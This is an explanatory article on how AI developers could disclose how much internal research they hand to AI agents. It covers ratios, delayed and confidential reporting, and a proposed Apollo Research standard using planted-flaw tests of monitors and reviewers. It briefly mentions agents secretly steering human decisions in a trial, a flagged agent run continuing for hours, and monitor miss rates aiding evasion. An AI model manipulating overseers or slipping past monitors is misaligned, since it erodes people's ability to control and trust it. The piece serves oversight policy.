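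Some strong evidence tells rivals little. The AI-run share of experimental compute is expensive to inflate, and by itself it doesn't reveal what the experiments were about or how many chips they used. Publishing a hash of each day's log gives away no secrets, although the hash becomes useful only when somebody later checks an entry against it. Benchmark scores of released models also reveal little, because anyone with access can repeat the tests, and competitors usually already have.

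### Ways to lower the cost

The easiest protection is to publish ratios without the totals. A company whose agents use 3,000 of its 10,000 experimental GPU-hours can report the same 30% as one whose agents use 300,000 of a million. Competitors can't tell the two companies apart, but an auditor also has no total to check against invoices and electricity bills. The ratio protects the total only until the company publishes another figure that lets readers calculate the total from it, as Anthropic's count of flags did.

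Delaying disclosure also makes it less useful to rivals. News that a large training run began last week is valuable to a competitor, but the same news is much less useful a year later. Old records are nearly as good as new ones for checking whether a company told the truth, especially if the company published their hashes at the time, but they are much less useful to a regulator who has to make a decision now. If models are improving twice as fast as before, a six-month delay leaves the public as far behind as a twelve-month delay used to. Brinsa makes a similar point about models that help build their successors. With such models, any oversight has to happen between an internal advance and its disclosure.

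Industry-wide figures don't hide individual companies' shares well, because there are only a few leading developers. Suppose the AI-run shares at three companies are 20%, 50% and 80%, and a government publishes the average of 50%. The first company can use its own share to calculate that the other two average 65%. With only two companies, each could work out the other's share exactly. Averages are also weaker evidence, because if one of the three companies exaggerates by 15 points, the average rises by five points and readers can't tell which company was responsible.

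Confidential reports to a government can contain all the totals, dates, job records and definitions. Officials could check these against each other, compare companies using one definition, and punish false statements. Competitors would learn something only from a leak or from how the government acted on the reports. The public would have to trust the officials' judgement, as readers now have to trust METR's. The government would also need enough staff who understand the records, and many people with that expertise work for the developers.

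White's letter shows that companies won't always volunteer such reports. Anthropic's plan to embed outside evaluators could preserve most of the evidence while revealing little proprietary information. The plan's value will depend on whether the evaluators can disagree with the company publicly, and whether the company can end the arrangement when they do.

These methods can be combined. A company could publish the AI-run share of its experiments every quarter, timestamp the job records behind it, show those records to an auditor in confidence, and release them after two years. Competitors would see only the percentage at first, and the records would be outdated by the time they were released. A company that lied about its share would know that the evidence would eventually become public.

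### Apollo Research's proposed minimum standard

Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. In a November 2026 proposal, they complain that companies disclose this information voluntarily, sporadically and each in its own units. They ask the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to set up a task force to quickly write a minimum standard. Companies would then report directly to government, publicly, or both, and independent third parties or government assessors would examine the reports.

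Pistillo and colleagues propose moving away from counts of activity such as code shares and agent-workdays, which they argue emphasize quantity over quality and are already saturated or soon will be. Their candidate measures mostly concern who reviews the agents' work and who makes the decisions.

| Subject | What a company would report | Likely value to rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Share of planted flaws that get past both AI monitors and human reviewers | Low |
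| Response | Time from an agent's action to a flag, from the flag to a review, and from the review to a fix | Low |
| Automation | Level from AL0 to AL5 for each category of task, and any line of research in which AI leads every task | Moderate to high |
| Agents' resources | Compute that agents can allocate to experiments at their own discretion, and their access to training runs and tests | Moderate |
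| Reserved decisions | List of decisions that only people may authorise | Very low |
| Human judgement | Share of deliberately flawed proposals from agents that people override | Very low |
| Breaches | Description of any case in which an agent made a reserved decision | Low |

Most of these measures would give competitors little help, so they are further exceptions to the pattern. A test with planted flaws is fairly strong evidence, because the tester knows the right answer in advance. In US airport security, for example, officials project images of fictitious weapons onto the X-ray screens and record how often screeners notice them. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of this kind for the human reviewers at AI companies, although Apollo Research has run similar tests on Anthropic's and OpenAI's AI monitors.

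The test results probably overstate how much reviewers catch on an ordinary day, because people look harder when they suspect a test. A company could also tip off its reviewers. Publishing a miss rate might help someone get past the monitors, which is a security risk even if no competitor gains from it.

Response times would show when human review is overloaded. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. At Anthropic, people review about 50 transcripts a week. At that rate, reading 5,000 flags from a single incident would take 100 weeks, though the company would presumably assign more people in an emergency.

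The automation measure requires more than an average like Anthropic's 26%, because an average can hide research that already runs without much human direction. Suppose a company has ten equally large lines of research. If AI leads every task in two of them and 7.5% of the tasks in each of the other eight, the company-wide share is 26%. It would also be 26% if AI led about a quarter of the tasks in every line. In the first case, people only supervise and approve the work in two of the lines, but the average doesn't show this. Reporting each line separately would reveal it, but would also show competitors which projects agents can handle from start to finish. This measure is therefore the best candidate for confidential reporting.

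The list of reserved decisions is easy to publish but may overstate how much control people have. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which AI agents were secretly assigned an option to favour, and people chose that option 86% of the time. Requiring a person to sign off on every large training run provides little oversight if that person nearly always agrees with the agent, so the proposal pairs the list with a test of how often people reject bad advice.

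### What companies and the law now ask for

In its September report, OpenAI argued that transparency about specific risks, incidents and safeguards is necessary but not sufficient. It also wants people to know how the leading models are advancing and how much they contribute to research inside the companies, so that everyone can have a meaningful say. Its November report provided some of this information, in sections on agent usage, researchers' time, experiments and model capability. But OpenAI chose the figures and their definitions, and it could stop publishing them.

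The law requires less. California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks and call for reports on the risks of internal use. Companies that have signed the European Union's Code of Practice commit to sharing safety and security reports on their models with the EU's AI Office. These documents can contain internal records, but Pistillo and colleagues find that existing and proposed rules mostly do not require specific information about how much research a company has handed to AI. The rules also generally do not require companies to let government assessors or embedded evaluators examine this.

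Published model reports describe one model at the time of its release. A company's agents may use several models, including some it never releases, and how the company divides work between agents and staff isn't a property of any model. A company could therefore describe every model it releases accurately and still leave out its AI-run share of compute and its automation levels.

Pistillo and colleagues suggest that policymakers could fix this without a new law by clarifying that existing risk assessments and transparency duties cover delegating research to AI. California may go further, as its Government Operations Agency has recommended requiring companies to report automation levels much like those Anthropic published voluntarily.
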